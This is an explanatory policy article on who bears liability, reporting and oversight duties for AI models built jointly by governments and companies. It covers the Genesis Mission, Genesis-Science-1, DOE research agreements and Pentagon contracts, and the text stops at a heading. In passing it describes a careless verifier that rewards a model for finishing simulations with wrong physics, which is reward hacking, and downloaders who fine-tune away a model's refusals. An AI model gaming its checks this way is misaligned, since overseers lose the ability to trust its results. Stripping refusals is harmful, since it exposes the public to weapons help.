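# Who is accountable for the safety of AI models that governments and companies build together

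## How governments and companies build AI models together

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers inside the program, called parameters or weights, until it performs well on examples. Training a large model takes a great deal of data and computing power, and people who know how to combine them. Governments and companies each have some of these. A national laboratory may have decades of experimental records, a supercomputer, and scientists who can tell when a plausible result is wrong. An AI company has engineers who have trained large models before, and investors who pay for the chips. Governments have long bought from companies, and the two now also train models together, especially in the United States and Europe. The US Department of Energy is building a science model with a start-up called Arcee AI.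 In Europe, consortia of universities, companies and public computing centres do similar work.

A jointly developed model is an AI model for which a public body and a company each supply an essential part of the data, computing power, training or testing. If such a model leaks confidential records, wrecks an experiment or helps someone make a weapon, each organisation's responsibility for preventing, reporting and paying for the failure depends on contracts, purchasing rules, injury law, governments' special protections in court and, more recently, AI safety statutes. Legislators and judges made most of these rules without joint AI projects in mind, and the rules do not always fit together.

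### The parties and the stages

Six kinds of party recur in these projects:

- The agency is the part of government that wants the model and sets its purpose.
- The national laboratory is a government research centre with its own machines, records and specialists.
- The laboratory operator is the company or university that runs a government-owned national laboratory under contract.
- The company trains the model, or does most of the training.
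- Outside data contributors are universities, other firms and research groups that hand over datasets, software or tests and take no part in the training run.
- Later users run the model once it exists, and some of them change it. If the developers publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, they may never learn who these users are.

Outsiders most often overlook the laboratory operator. The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, but only the National Energy Technology Laboratory is staffed by the Department's own employees. At the other 16, the government owns the facilities, while a contractor hires the scientists and manages the work. The University of California, for example, manages Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for the Department's Office of Science (Berkeley Lab, 2026). A Berkeley scientist who writes a test for a new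 model is therefore a state university employee working in a federal building on a federal programme. When officials speak of "Department scientists", they often mean people the Department does not employ. So "the government" in a joint project is often two legal entities, the agency and the operator, and an injured person who wants to sue faces different rules for each.

Work on a model goes through six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first gather and clean the data. In pretraining, traditionally the most expensive stage, the model learns general patterns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves by showing it good answers, setting it tasks that are scored automatically, and training it to refuse certain requests. Evaluation tests the model for both ability and danger. At release, developers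 make the model available to others, and deployment is its use in real work.

A mistake made at one stage can cause harm at a later one. Suppose a contributor's chemistry collection includes a recipe for a nerve agent. The company overlooks it when cleaning the data, and the model learns it in pretraining. Post-training then teaches the model to refuse questions about nerve agents, so a tester who only asks directly finds nothing wrong. Later, a user downloads the weights and trains the model to stop refusing. The contributor, company, tester and user all played a part, and each can blame one of the others.

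### Four kinds of accountability

People use the word accountability loosely. It covers four duties, which are worth keeping apart because different parties can owe them:

- to prevent harm, for instance by testing the model, keeping dangerous data out of it or stopping a release;
- to report a failure to a partner, a regulator or the public;
- to pay for the harm, either directly to the injured person or by reimbursing someone who has already paid;
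- to answer for it in public, which means explaining to a legislature, an auditor or the press what happened and who decided what.

In a single project, a company might have to test the model, an agency might have to notify other agencies, the national treasury might have to pay damages, and an official who never saw the model might have to testify about it. This split is fine as long as someone is responsible for each duty. An accountability gap is a failure that no party has an enforceable duty to prevent, report or pay for. A promise on a project's website usually doesn't create an enforceable duty, because it gives nobody the right to go to court. Having to answer to the public doesn't close a gap by itself either, because a minister can apologise to a committee for a loss that no one has to compensate.

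*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, describes the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson rejected the common solution of blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy, because that person often neither knew of the decision nor could have changed it. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because then no individual in it is held responsible. He preferred to ask what each official contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. This is harder to do for a joint AI project, because some of the contributors work for companies and universities that have their own contracts and secrets.

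### The Genesis Mission

Most of the current American projects belong to the Genesis Mission, an AI for science programme that President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and that the Department of Energy leads. In December 2025, 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed memoranda of understanding, which are written statements of intent that courts usually do not enforce. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) states that the signatories had either expressed interest or already had projects with the Department. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that more than 15 federal agencies had joined by July 2026, with over 5 billion dollars in federal commitments. In October, the Department of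 Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reported that the first year's portfolio came to 297 projects. Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools* (2026) reported the same day that 11 partners had committed 2.4 billion dollars in AI tools and computing credits, including 1 billion from Nvidia.

Teams partner with companies partly because some funding requires it. Wilkinson notes that large teams needed a private partner to apply for one $293 million funding round, and that the summer's 278 team awards involved more companies than universities, laboratories or nonprofits.

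The programme's closest equivalent to a shared organisation for building models is the Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, which draws on all 17 laboratories as well as industry and universities. The Department of Energy's *ModCon* (2026), a set of slides from May, lists Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory as director and a lead for each function. Nathan Hodas of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory leads a group for AI security and safety. Stefan Wild of Berkeley Lab leads evaluation, and his group is building a test suite that, according to the lab, will measure robustness and scientific validity, among other things. Another team handles partnerships. Its listed tasks are to match outside partners with laboratory resources, speed up agreements, and protect intellectual property and data. The list does not include dividing liability, though a slide may not show the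 legal team's full remit.

Officials and companies call almost all of this work partnership, but it includes two arrangements that differ in ways that matter for accountability. Sometimes a company supplies a finished model to the government as a customer, having alone chosen the data, run the training and decided which requests the model should refuse. In joint training, the public body's own choices also shape the model's weights. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* describes an arrangement that begins with the government as a customer. Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, will provide models to the national laboratories, and the Department can then customise them for its own data. Reflection will also use the Department's computers as the work spreads across Genesis projects.

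Customising a company's model can turn a supplied product into a jointly built model. Once laboratory staff retrain the model on laboratory records, the new version has two makers, and a fault in it may come from either. The Department of Energy expects to do this often. Its April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, promises leading reasoning models tuned for the needs of the Department and its National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after nuclear weapons. It also promises agents (software that plans and carries out tasks) built on models from American companies. A company that gives a laboratory credits to query an existing commercial model is supplying a product, however large the credit.

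### Genesis-Science-1

Genesis-Science-1 is a clearer case of joint development from the start, and the parties have described their division of work in unusual detail. Arcee AI and the Department of Energy announced it on 22 July 2026. Two weeks later the Department presented it as the first of a planned class of open-weight science models (Department of Energy, 2026). Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a language model with roughly a trillion parameters and software that lets it carry out long scientific tasks. A researcher might ask it to modernise an old program for a supercomputer, restart a simulation that stopped halfway, or work out why two sets of logs differ. It will therefore run code and use tools, so its errors can do damage in more ways than a wrong answer on a screen can.

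Arcee is small for such a job. Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million* that the company, founded in 2023, had spent about $20 million on its four open-weight models, the largest of which has 400 billion parameters. In September 2026 it raised money at a valuation of $1 billion. One source put the amount raised at $150 million or more, and Arcee plans to put part of it into the partnership with the Department. A company of this size could pay for an ordinary lawsuit, but a disaster at a laboratory, or one that a downloaded copy of one of its models caused elsewhere, could cost more than the company has.

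#### Computing power and data

Arcee secures the computing power and curates the training data, so it has final control over what goes into the model. Much of the raw material comes from the national laboratories: experimental measurements, simulation outputs, logs from supercomputer runs, chemistry and materials collections, and research software. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), this material enters the project only after the Department's release review. Such reviews ordinarily check individual documents or datasets for classified, export-controlled or proprietary content. Neither party has said who checks for a separate risk, that a model could combine many harmless items into something dangerous.

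Universities, companies and nonprofit groups can contribute too, through a portal that Argonne hosts. They keep ownership of what they share and set the terms for its use. The Department of Energy (2026) puts their applications through a review that it governs itself, with advice from universities, laboratories and industry. The review has five gates:

1. scientific fit
2. rights and handling
3. whether the experts and evaluations are ready
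4. technical integration
5. final selection for the programme

None of the five is named for safety. A reviewer could still object to a hazardous dataset under one of the existing headings, most plausibly rights and handling, but reviewers aren't required at any gate to look for hazards. They also see only descriptions and metadata, because that is all the application form collects and contributors don't hand over scientific material until later. Reviewers had little time as well. For the first round of pretraining data, applications closed on 14 August and the chosen contributors had to deliver by 28 August. In those two weeks, a reviewer could judge what a contributor said about a dataset, but checking the dataset itself would fall to whoever received it, probably Arcee, as curator.

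#### Training

Arcee does both the pretraining and the post-training, and says it is building Genesis-Science-1 on the next generation of its own Trinity models. Some of the model's behaviour may therefore predate anything the Department supplied, and after an accident the two sides could disagree about which behaviour came from Trinity and which came from the joint work.

The Department's influence is strongest in post-training. Laboratory scientists define the tasks that the model should learn, and Arcee turns approved laboratory material into what it calls workbenches, each of which reproduces a real research job with its code, data, logs, half-finished results and failures. Outside contributors may add demonstrations, practice tasks and verifiers, which are programs that check automatically whether an attempt succeeded. A careless verifier can do lasting harm. If it accepts any simulation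 that finishes, even one with the wrong physics, training will reward the model for finishing simulations. In that case, the contributor wrote the verifier, the Department's process selected the contributor and Arcee ran the training.

#### Evaluation

Testing is the stage that the parties share most closely. Laboratory scientists design the evaluations, Arcee conducts them, and the scientists validate the results. Outsiders can also submit tests. One clear advantage is that the company does not design its own tests. But if a danger is missed, the fault could lie with whoever designed the test, ran it, or accepted the result.

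The published standard for success concerns scientific quality. The model must carry a job from plan to report, change course when the evidence changes, recover when a tool fails, and leave a record that another researcher can inspect. Experts will judge whether its conclusions are sound. At the launch, Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Genesis Mission, called the model "answerable to the scientists who do" the real work of the laboratories, which in context means answerable for good science. Neither the Department nor Arcee has listed on the project's pages the dangerous abilities they will test for, such as help with weapons or with breaking into computer systems. The Department plans safety benchmarks for Genesis models in general, and ModCon has a safety group, but the project's pages don't describe a role for either in Genesis-Science-1.

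#### Release and deployment

Arcee will also handle the release, which is to include the weights, a technical report and public demonstrations. It is less clear who can stop the release. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* says, "People will approve decisions involving safety, security, publication, and resource use," but the Department names no office or person. The approver could be an Arcee manager, a laboratory scientist on a contractor's payroll or a federal official, and the legal consequences would differ in each case. The sentence also follows a description of the model's day-to-day operation, so it may cover only decisions during a research job, such as whether to publish a finding or book more supercomputer time, and not the decision to publish the weights. Publishing the weights is irreversible because a developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

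During use, the main safeguard is the software that Arcee is building around the model. It confines approved tools to isolated test environments, manages retries, and records prompts, code changes, datasets and conclusions. After an accident, an investigator could trace this record back step by step. The model will not have blanket access to the Department's systems. But Arcee's list of planned releases does not include this software, and anyone with the weights can run them without it.

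The Department of Energy warns those who run Genesis-Science-1 that open weights do not remove the need for permissions, audit logs and other controls. It says, "The institution responsible for the work must still design and enforce those controls." This is sound engineering advice, because only the institution that runs a model knows what it has connected the model to. But it has two weaknesses as a way of assigning responsibility. The warning is a statement on a web page, so it binds a hospital or university only if a licence or a law repeats it. And an institution can control how it uses the model, but it has little means of finding a flaw that came in with the training data. The Department is also inviting outside teams to adapt the model for particular sciences, which may add more parties to the chain of responsibility. Each team will be both a user of Genesis-Science-1 and the maker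 of a new model.

#### Status and legal agreement

Arcee promised the release for later in 2026. In mid-November its home page, *Building Open Intelligence*, still carried the July announcement and offered only Trinity models, so the questions about deployment still concern a planned release.

The agreement between Arcee and the Department of Energy does not appear on the project's portal or in either side's announcements. In late October, the Department's page of Genesis Mission resources listed four documents: the national science challenges, the list of awards, and reports on a university summit and on workforce development. None is a contract with Arcee. The two sides have published how they divide the work, but not who must tell whom about a failure, whether either has promised to cover the other's losses, or whether Arcee must carry insurance. Those terms are normally in the contract,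 which is often a cooperative research agreement when a federal laboratory does research with a company.

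## What cooperative research agreements say about liability

In the United States, section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code, *Cooperative research and development agreements*, lets each federal agency permit its laboratory directors to sign cooperative research agreements, or CRADAs, with outside partners. Under the statute's definition, the government can contribute staff, facilities, equipment, intellectual property and other resources through its laboratories, "but not funds", while the partner can also contribute money. A company that receives federal money for a joint model therefore needs a separate agreement for that money, and the two agreements may contain different terms.

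Before the operator of a contractor-run laboratory can sign an agreement, the agency normally has to approve both the agreement and a joint work statement, which sets out the purpose, cost and division of the work. The U.S. Code requires the agency to give these laboratories model agreements to standardize practice. The model for the national laboratories comes with the Department of Energy's internal order *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2016), last revised in October 2024. Negotiations start from this model, which has 13 articles. Laboratories adapt the articles, so a signed contract can differ from the model, but the Department's lawyers at headquarters must approve changes to certain marked passages.

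The model agreement was plainly not written with AI in mind. Article VII states that the parties will create no computer software, a sentence an AI project would have to replace. A later version, the Department of Energy's *Stevenson-Wydler (15 USC 3710a) Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2019), replaces it with a duty to deposit the code at a federal software centre. The liability articles are the same in both versions.

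### The parties and the disclaimer

Only the laboratory operator and the company sign the model agreement. The federal government approves it and benefits from several of its clauses, but isn't a party. The operator signs under its own contract with the Department. The Department can take over the administration of the agreement by notifying the company, and the operator then has no further responsibilities under the agreement except those concerning confidential information. If that happened halfway through a training project, the company would have a new counterpart in place of the operator that chose the data.

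An operator can begin work before the agreement has final approval if it gets a preliminary determination from the Department, which tries to give one within three business days. The operator then has ten business days to submit the signed agreement. During this period, it bears all the risk of its own work. Senior officials may cap the cost or liability an operator takes on this way, and the order gives $2 million as an example. A laboratory that hands over the wrong dataset before final approval could therefore be worse off than one that does so afterward.

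Under the disclaimer in Article IV, the government, the operator and the company give no warranty (an enforceable promise of quality) for the research or anything it produces. None of them is liable for "special, consequential, or incidental damages". Consequential damages are losses that follow from the initial damage. If a joint model deletes a laboratory's simulation files, the cost of restoring them may count as a direct loss, but three months of lost research would probably be consequential, so the laboratory could not recover the value of that research from the company.

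This disclaimer applies to the parties that agreed to it. A technician injured by a badly instructed robot hasn't agreed to it, so Article IV generally can't remove the technician's right to sue.

The wording also covers the model's outputs more clearly than its inputs. Article IV applies to information and products that the parties make or develop under the agreement, but much of the training data will be older than the agreement. A company that suffers a loss because a laboratory's old records were wrong could argue that the disclaimer doesn't cover them. The laboratory would reply that it never promised the records were right. In undated comments to the Department, the *CRADA, WFO, PUA and NPUA Comparison Table, with suggested changes*, IBM proposed settling the point by extending the disclaimer to everything the parties furnish, including data, and adding that nobody warrants these items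 as safe for any purpose. For a joint AI model, that would make it harder to recover anything from whoever supplied a hazardous dataset.

### The product indemnity

Under Article V, the main liability clause, the company indemnifies the government and the operator. It promises to cover their losses and legal costs when a product, process or service derived from the joint work injures someone or damages property. The promise has no upper limit, but it excludes liability that results from "negligent acts, willful misconduct or omissions" of the operator and the government. The model agreement contains no matching promise to the company.

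Suppose a company sells an AI laboratory assistant based on a joint model, and a chemist at a hospital follows a wrong instruction from it and gets burned. The chemist sues both the company and the operator of the laboratory that helped train the model. Under Article V, the company must pay the operator's legal fees and any damages the operator owes, unless the operator was negligent. The article gives the chemist no direct compensation, because it covers only who pays if the claim reaches the operator or the government.

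The company also gets some protection. The operator or the government must tell the company about the claim as promptly and fully as practical, let it take part in the defence and control that defence as far as the law permits, and give it reasonable help. They can't settle at the company's expense without its consent, unless a final court decree requires the settlement.

#### Financial loss

Article V covers losses "arising from personal injury or property damage". A burned chemist's lost wages would probably qualify, because they follow from an injury. Purely financial losses do not qualify, such as when a manufacturer scraps a year's development work because a joint model miscalculated the strength of an alloy, but no one is injured and no property is damaged. A leak of personal records would usually fall outside the clause too.

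Deleted or corrupted data is a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether the data is property and whether losing it is damage. These are among the most likely harms from an AI model, so an indemnity designed around physical accidents does not cover the government or the operator for many ordinary failures. They could still try to recover their losses from the company under general law.

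#### Open weights

The indemnity extends to products that the company's "assignees, or licensees" make, use or sell. People who download open weights normally receive a licence from the developer. On a literal reading, each of them is a licensee, so the company must reimburse the government and the operator for claims over injuries that any of them causes, for as long as copies exist. This duty would matter if people injured by a downloaded copy sued the laboratory that supplied the data or approved the tests, perhaps because the person who ran the copy was anonymous or had no money.

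The company could reasonably answer that the indemnity doesn't cover injuries caused by downloaders. The Department of Energy explains in its guidance that the indemnity is for injuries from the partner's own "commercialization and use" of the results. In an ordinary licence, a company chooses its licensee, charges a fee and can demand an indemnity. The Department relies on this practice when the partner is a state university, by requiring the university's licensees to promise to cover the government, the operator and the university. A stranger who downloads model weights makes no such promise unless the licence contains one, and even then it would be difficult to collect on. The company might also argue that a downloader needs no licence if copyright doesn't protect the weights, though this would be somewhat inconsistent with its own decision to issue one.

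The narrower reading fits the purpose of the wording better, though it is less literal. Before release, a sentence defining "licensee" would settle which reading is meant.

Article V applies to a product "derived from the work performed under this CRADA", whichever part of the product caused the harm. If the company starts from a model it already owned, as Arcee is doing with Genesis-Science-1, the indemnity could therefore cover harm from a flaw in the older model once the new one is released.

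#### Use by the laboratory

Article V states that the government and the operator do not count as licensees merely because they have reserved rights to use the results. If a laboratory runs the joint model under those rights and an accident follows, the company will argue that it owes nothing because the laboratory used the model for itself and is not one of the users whose accidents the agreement requires the company to cover.

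The indemnity covers injuries that result from the "making" of a product by the company, as well as from its use. If the company trained the model badly, the operator could also argue that an injury at the laboratory resulted from the making. The company could reply that the sentence about reserved rights would then have very little effect. If the weights are open, a laboratory that downloads them under the public licence may be a licensee because of that licence rather than its reserved rights. Whether the indemnity applies could therefore depend on where the laboratory got the file.

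#### Shared fault

The exception for negligence may matter most in practice. In traditional technology transfer, a laboratory might license a battery design and have little to do with the factory. In a joint AI project, the laboratory helps shape the model at several stages, so after almost any serious failure, the company could identify a laboratory decision that contributed to it.

The exception also covers the laboratory's omissions, such as failing to notice a dangerous chemistry file or to test for an obvious misuse, so the company need not show a positive act. The punctuation leaves unclear whether an omission must be negligent. The model agreement also gives no method for dividing a loss when both sides were careless. The phrase "any liability resulting from" the laboratory's conduct could release the company from only the laboratory's share or from the whole claim. The indemnity is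 therefore most certain when the laboratory did little, which is seldom the case with a jointly developed AI model.

### Alternatives to the standard indemnity

The Department of Energy has approved four alternatives to Article V:

- The company can "hold harmless" the government and the operator. The wording is close to the standard clause, but without the detailed terms on notice, defence and settlement.
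- A state body, such as a public university, can pass the duty to whoever licenses its results, because most states prohibit indemnities.
- The company or the operator can buy product liability insurance, which suits work with a high risk of injury or damage.
- The parties can leave out the indemnity if the company will put its results in the public domain or is unlikely to commercialise them.

A short-form agreement for projects of up to $2 million also uses the hold-harmless wording. Partners must accept that form as a whole.

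The Department requires an indemnity because the company may use the research commercially. If patents, copyright or confidentiality restrict the results so that someone can profit from them, or if a specific laboratory technology is transferred, the company must protect the government and the operator from injury and damage claims caused by its commercial use. Taxpayers have helped pay for the research and should not also insure the company's products. This reason is weaker when the results are free to everyone.

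Strictly speaking, most open-weight models don't qualify for the public-domain exception. A work is in the public domain when nobody holds rights in it, but most open-weight developers keep their copyright and license it on generous terms. They may also sell hosting or support. A contracting officer, the federal official who administers the operator's contract, might still accept that the results are unlikely to be commercialised. That route requires facts showing little or no risk of liability, which would be hard to produce for a large model that can run code.

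A company could meet the public-domain test by giving up all its rights. The guidance then requires a disclaimer that the Department has approved, but no assessment of how dangerous the results are. This makes sense for a dataset about soil, but it would also let a company publish the weights of a capable AI model, which cannot be undone, and owe no indemnity while the laboratory remained exposed to claims. If the company later decides to sell a product based on the results, it must accept the indemnity in an amendment or a side agreement.

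The suggested insurance clause deals more directly with danger, but it requires cover for the life of any resulting product. A downloadable model has no obvious end of life, and an insurer would probably want a fixed term.

In its *CRADA, WFO, PUA and NPUA Comparison Table, with suggested changes*, IBM accepted that a company should give some product indemnity, but proposed that the duty begin only if the company itself used the joint work in making, using or selling something. It also proposed limiting legal fees to reasonable ones and widening the exception for the laboratory's fault to cover people acting for the laboratory. Another proposed change would have worked against the company, because the exception would have applied only if the laboratory's fault "directly" caused the loss. A laboratory that supplied a bad file at the start of training could then argue that the company's later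 decisions came between the file and the loss.

IBM also objected to the wording on settlements. It asked the Department when a court would ever order a settlement that the company had not agreed to, since courts usually give judgment and leave settlements to the parties. The wording IBM questioned is still in the 2024 revision.

### Reporting a failure or stopping a release

None of the model agreement's 13 articles requires the company or the operator to report a safety incident. Article X, on reports and publications, requires a public abstract at the start, a final report at the end and, if the Department asks, other scientific information from the project. A final report might describe a dangerous failure, but it could arrive long after people needed to know about it. The intellectual property duties are much more exact. Each side must disclose a new invention to the other and to the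 Department within two months of the inventor's written report to the patent staff, and for five years the Department can request annual reports on how the company is using the results.

In two other types of laboratory contract, reproduced in IBM's comparison table, the Department required the outside partner to report patent or copyright claims promptly and in reasonable detail. IBM asked the Department to delete that duty, arguing that court procedure already gave the government enough protection. A patent claim usually arrives in a lawyer's letter, but the people testing a model may be the only ones who know that it has started to give dangerous answers, so court procedure is a poor substitute for a duty to tell the other side.

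The parties can add a warning duty to the agreement. It must include a statement of work that assigns tasks and reporting, and a laboratory could use that statement to require notice within a day of any serious failure. Otherwise, the nearest equivalent is the condition in Article V that the operator or the government tell the company about a claim. That condition applies only after someone makes a claim, and the penalty for ignoring it is the loss of the indemnity.

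Confidentiality rules could also delay a safety warning. Under Article VII, the operator may not disclose marked proprietary information to outsiders without written approval, though it may share it with federal employees, who would commit a crime by leaking it. The duty also ends for information that a party discloses "by operation of law", so a statute requiring incident reports would override it. Without such a statute, an operator who finds a flaw through the company's confidential records can alert the Department but may need the company's permission to alert a university that runs the same model.

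The Department of Energy has a procedure for local offices to notify senior officials in Washington when unusual circumstances in an existing or proposed project raise concern. The procedure's examples include unusual health or safety issues and the potential for major economic effects or public controversy. Local staff use their judgment about what to report, except in a few fixed categories. An AI incident could easily qualify, but the procedure gives the company, other laboratories and the public no right to be told about it.

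Under Article X, each party has 30 days to object in writing before the other publishes, and the publishing party must consider the objections. If releasing model weights counts as publication, the laboratory can object to a release but can't veto it. A more detailed alternative clause limits the reviewing party further, allowing objections only if the publication contains its proprietary information, protected project information, certain export-controlled information or material that would spoil a patent application. A scientist who believed that a model could help someone make a toxin would need to frame that concern as an export-control objection.

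The strongest safety clause is optional, and the Department tells laboratories to add it when the company's staff will work on site. The clause requires the company to take "all reasonable precautions" to protect other people's health and safety in its work under the agreement, and to obey the laboratory's rules. If the company breaks those rules, the operator can order it to stop its activities at the laboratory. A company that trains the model in a commercial data centre may never have to sign the clause, and even if it did, the clause would not let the operator stop work at the data centre.

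### NIST's AI consortium

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used cooperative research agreements for a much larger group. In 2023 it announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which brought together more than 280 organisations to develop ways of measuring and testing AI. Members contribute expertise, data, products or models. Unlike the Department of Energy's contractor-run laboratories, NIST signs these agreements on behalf of the government.

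Article 7.2 of the consortium's 2023 agreement also contains an indemnity, but with an exception for gross negligence, a much more serious lapse than ordinary carelessness. Under the Department of Energy's wording, a company can refuse to cover a loss caused by laboratory staff's ordinary carelessness. If the only exception is for gross negligence, the company has to pay for that loss too. During shared testing, a government tester who forgets to run one of forty checks has probably been careless, but a court might hesitate to call that gross negligence.

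In May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and widened its purpose from safety to measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting American AI technology. The consortium now works through six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security that restarts a group from the earlier consortium. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment to their agreements.

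The clearest new term limits what members may say publicly. Under NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July, a member may describe its participation only in a fixed paragraph, which states that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product. NIST will take "appropriate action" against members that go further, and it wants to approve opinion articles before they are published. The rule usefully stops companies from presenting membership as a safety certificate, but it could also discourage a member from explaining in public how a consortium test missed a danger. It does not remove any statutory duty.

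The announcement and the FAQs describe changes to the consortium's name, aims and publicity rules but don't mention a change to the indemnity. A company that joined in 2024 should compare its amendment with the original agreement before assuming the old terms still apply.

### Memoranda and the Genesis Mission's agreements

A memorandum of understanding usually creates fewer duties than a cooperative research agreement, but the title alone doesn't determine whether a document is binding. Courts look at the wording and at whether both sides meant to be bound. Federal memoranda often include a sentence disclaiming enforceable rights and funding commitments. A confidentiality clause in the same document may still be binding if the parties wrote it as a firm promise.

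In 2024, NIST's AI Safety Institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI under which it would receive access to new models before and after release (Campus Technology, *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2024). If the memoranda have only the usual non-binding terms and a company withholds a model, the institute can end the cooperation or complain in public, but it can't get a court to order access. A non-binding memorandum also doesn't excuse anyone from the general law, so a company that injures someone through carelessness can't defend itself by showing that its partnership with the government was informal.

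The 24 organisations that signed memoranda with the Department of Energy for the Genesis Mission may later sign cooperative research agreements. Under Article XIII of the Department's model agreement, the signed contract and its annexes would contain everything the parties had agreed and would replace earlier promises on the same subject. If a company had promised in a memorandum to share its safety tests, the laboratory would need to have that promise written into the contract.

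The executive order that launched the Genesis Mission directed the Secretary of Energy to develop standard frameworks for partnerships, including cooperative research agreements and agreements on sharing data and models. It required clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation, and strict rules on data access, cybersecurity and the vetting of collaborators. It did not require a standard way to divide liability or a common duty to report failures.

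The Genesis Mission Consortium adds a membership organisation to these arrangements. The Department of Energy describes it as a single access point for partners, with working groups on model development and validation, data, computing, and robotics. TechWerx, an intermediary that the research institute RTI International manages for the Department, administers it. MeriTalk reported that the consortium will also execute agreements and track projects. But RTI International describes the working groups as a way to collaborate "under future project agreements". It therefore seems that joining helps organisations find each other, and that the contract for each project sets out how they divide the risk.

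Projects that receive federal money can have two contracts. The Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612* is a template for Genesis Mission funding. OT stands for "other transaction", a flexible kind of federal agreement outside the usual purchasing rules. The Department and the recipient sign a funding agreement, while a separate project agreement divides the intellectual property and governs the recipient's collaboration with others, including the national laboratories. After an accident, lawyers would have to read both. Under the Department's guidance on cooperative research agreements, when a partner uses money from another federal award, the parties should resolve any inconsistency between the documents in negotiation or state which one controls. Parties building a joint AI model would do well to check the terms on indemnities and incident reports for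 such inconsistencies.

### The European pattern

European research consortia also tend to sign two documents. The EU funding body sets terms for the recipients in a grant agreement. The recipients then make a consortium agreement among themselves, often from a template called DESCA, which universities, research institutes and companies developed for EU projects.

DESCA divides risk more evenly than the Department of Energy's model. No partner warrants the information or materials it supplies, and partners generally don't have to compensate each other for indirect losses such as lost profits. The template also caps each partner's total liability to the others, typically at one or two times its share of the project's costs. A university with a €400,000 share and a cap of one times that share would owe its partners at most €400,000, even if its faulty data ruined a training run worth €4 million.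 The cap does not apply if a partner caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence.

DESCA makes each partner solely responsible for harm to outsiders caused by its own work or its own use of the project's results. A company therefore doesn't have to cover a public laboratory's losses merely because the company sells the product. This rule works well when the cause is clear, such as a fire in one partner's equipment. With a jointly trained model, though, the partners may be unable to tell whose contribution caused a dangerous answer, and DESCA has no formula for dividing responsibility when the cause is unknown. The cap doesn't protect them against claims from an injured outsider either, because it limits only what partners owe each other.

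The EU's model grant agreement protects the funder more strongly. The EU body accepts no liability for damage that the project causes to the recipients or anyone else, even in cases of gross negligence. The recipients must compensate it for its own losses if they caused them deliberately or through gross negligence. They must also inform it immediately of events likely to affect or delay the project. This would often include a serious accident during training, so European partners have a contractual reason to report one, which the American model agreement does not provide. They might not have to report a dangerous flaw that causes no delay.

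## Who sets the safeguards in government purchases and military models

Partners in a cooperative research agreement each have some say over their shared project. In a purchase, the agency writes the requirements, the company delivers the product, and the agency inspects it, accepts it and pays. The company must do the safety work described in the contract, plus whatever the general law requires of any seller. If the requirements specify accuracy on satellite images but don't mention chemical weapons risks, the company can deliver a model that nobody tested for those risks and still fulfill the contract.

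Under the usual federal supply clause, an agency generally cannot reject a product after accepting it, except for hidden defects, fraud or gross mistakes amounting to fraud. Dangerous behavior that appears only under rare prompts might count as a hidden defect, but the agency would have to show that a reasonable inspection would have missed it. The company could respond that testers try only a tiny share of what users will ask.

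A contractor with second thoughts can't easily stop work. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that defence contracts under the ordinary purchasing rules require a company to keep working while a dispute is pending. Stopping would probably breach the contract, and would damage the performance record that officials consult before the next award. Google faced this problem with Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees asked the company to cancel the contract. Management refused, but later declined to seek follow-on contracts.

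The Pentagon also tries to buy the right to change the AI systems it receives. Guidance from August 2025 explains how its contracting officers can secure rights to modify and upgrade them, in some cases without the original developer. Whoever can retrain a model can also remove its refusals, so control of the safeguards may depend on an intellectual property clause. According to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026), the regulations don't make clear who owns the retrained version, and the government may claim the fine-tuned weights because it paid for the fine-tuning, even if the underlying model was entirely commercial.

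### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, issued a strategy to speed up military adoption of commercial AI. Lee, Barna and colleagues (2026) report in *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that the Pentagon wants the newest models within 30 days of public release, and faster security approvals and evaluations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also described a team with the power to waive requirements not imposed by statute. One of the strategy's seven lead projects, GenAI.mil, offers models to military and civilian staff at every classification level.

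The strategy uses "responsible AI" narrowly to mean models without ideological tuning and with no limits on use beyond those in law. Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Under such a term, a company can't forbid a use that the law permits.

The term settles who decides what is allowed, but a lawful use can still be beyond a model's ability. Someone has to test for that, and the strategy calls for faster testing. As a partial counterweight, Congress's defence authorisation act for 2026 requires a security framework for AI systems and a team to develop ways of complying with ethical principles in AI purchases. Lee and colleagues think the Pentagon may implement both in a way that favours speed.

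### The dispute with Anthropic

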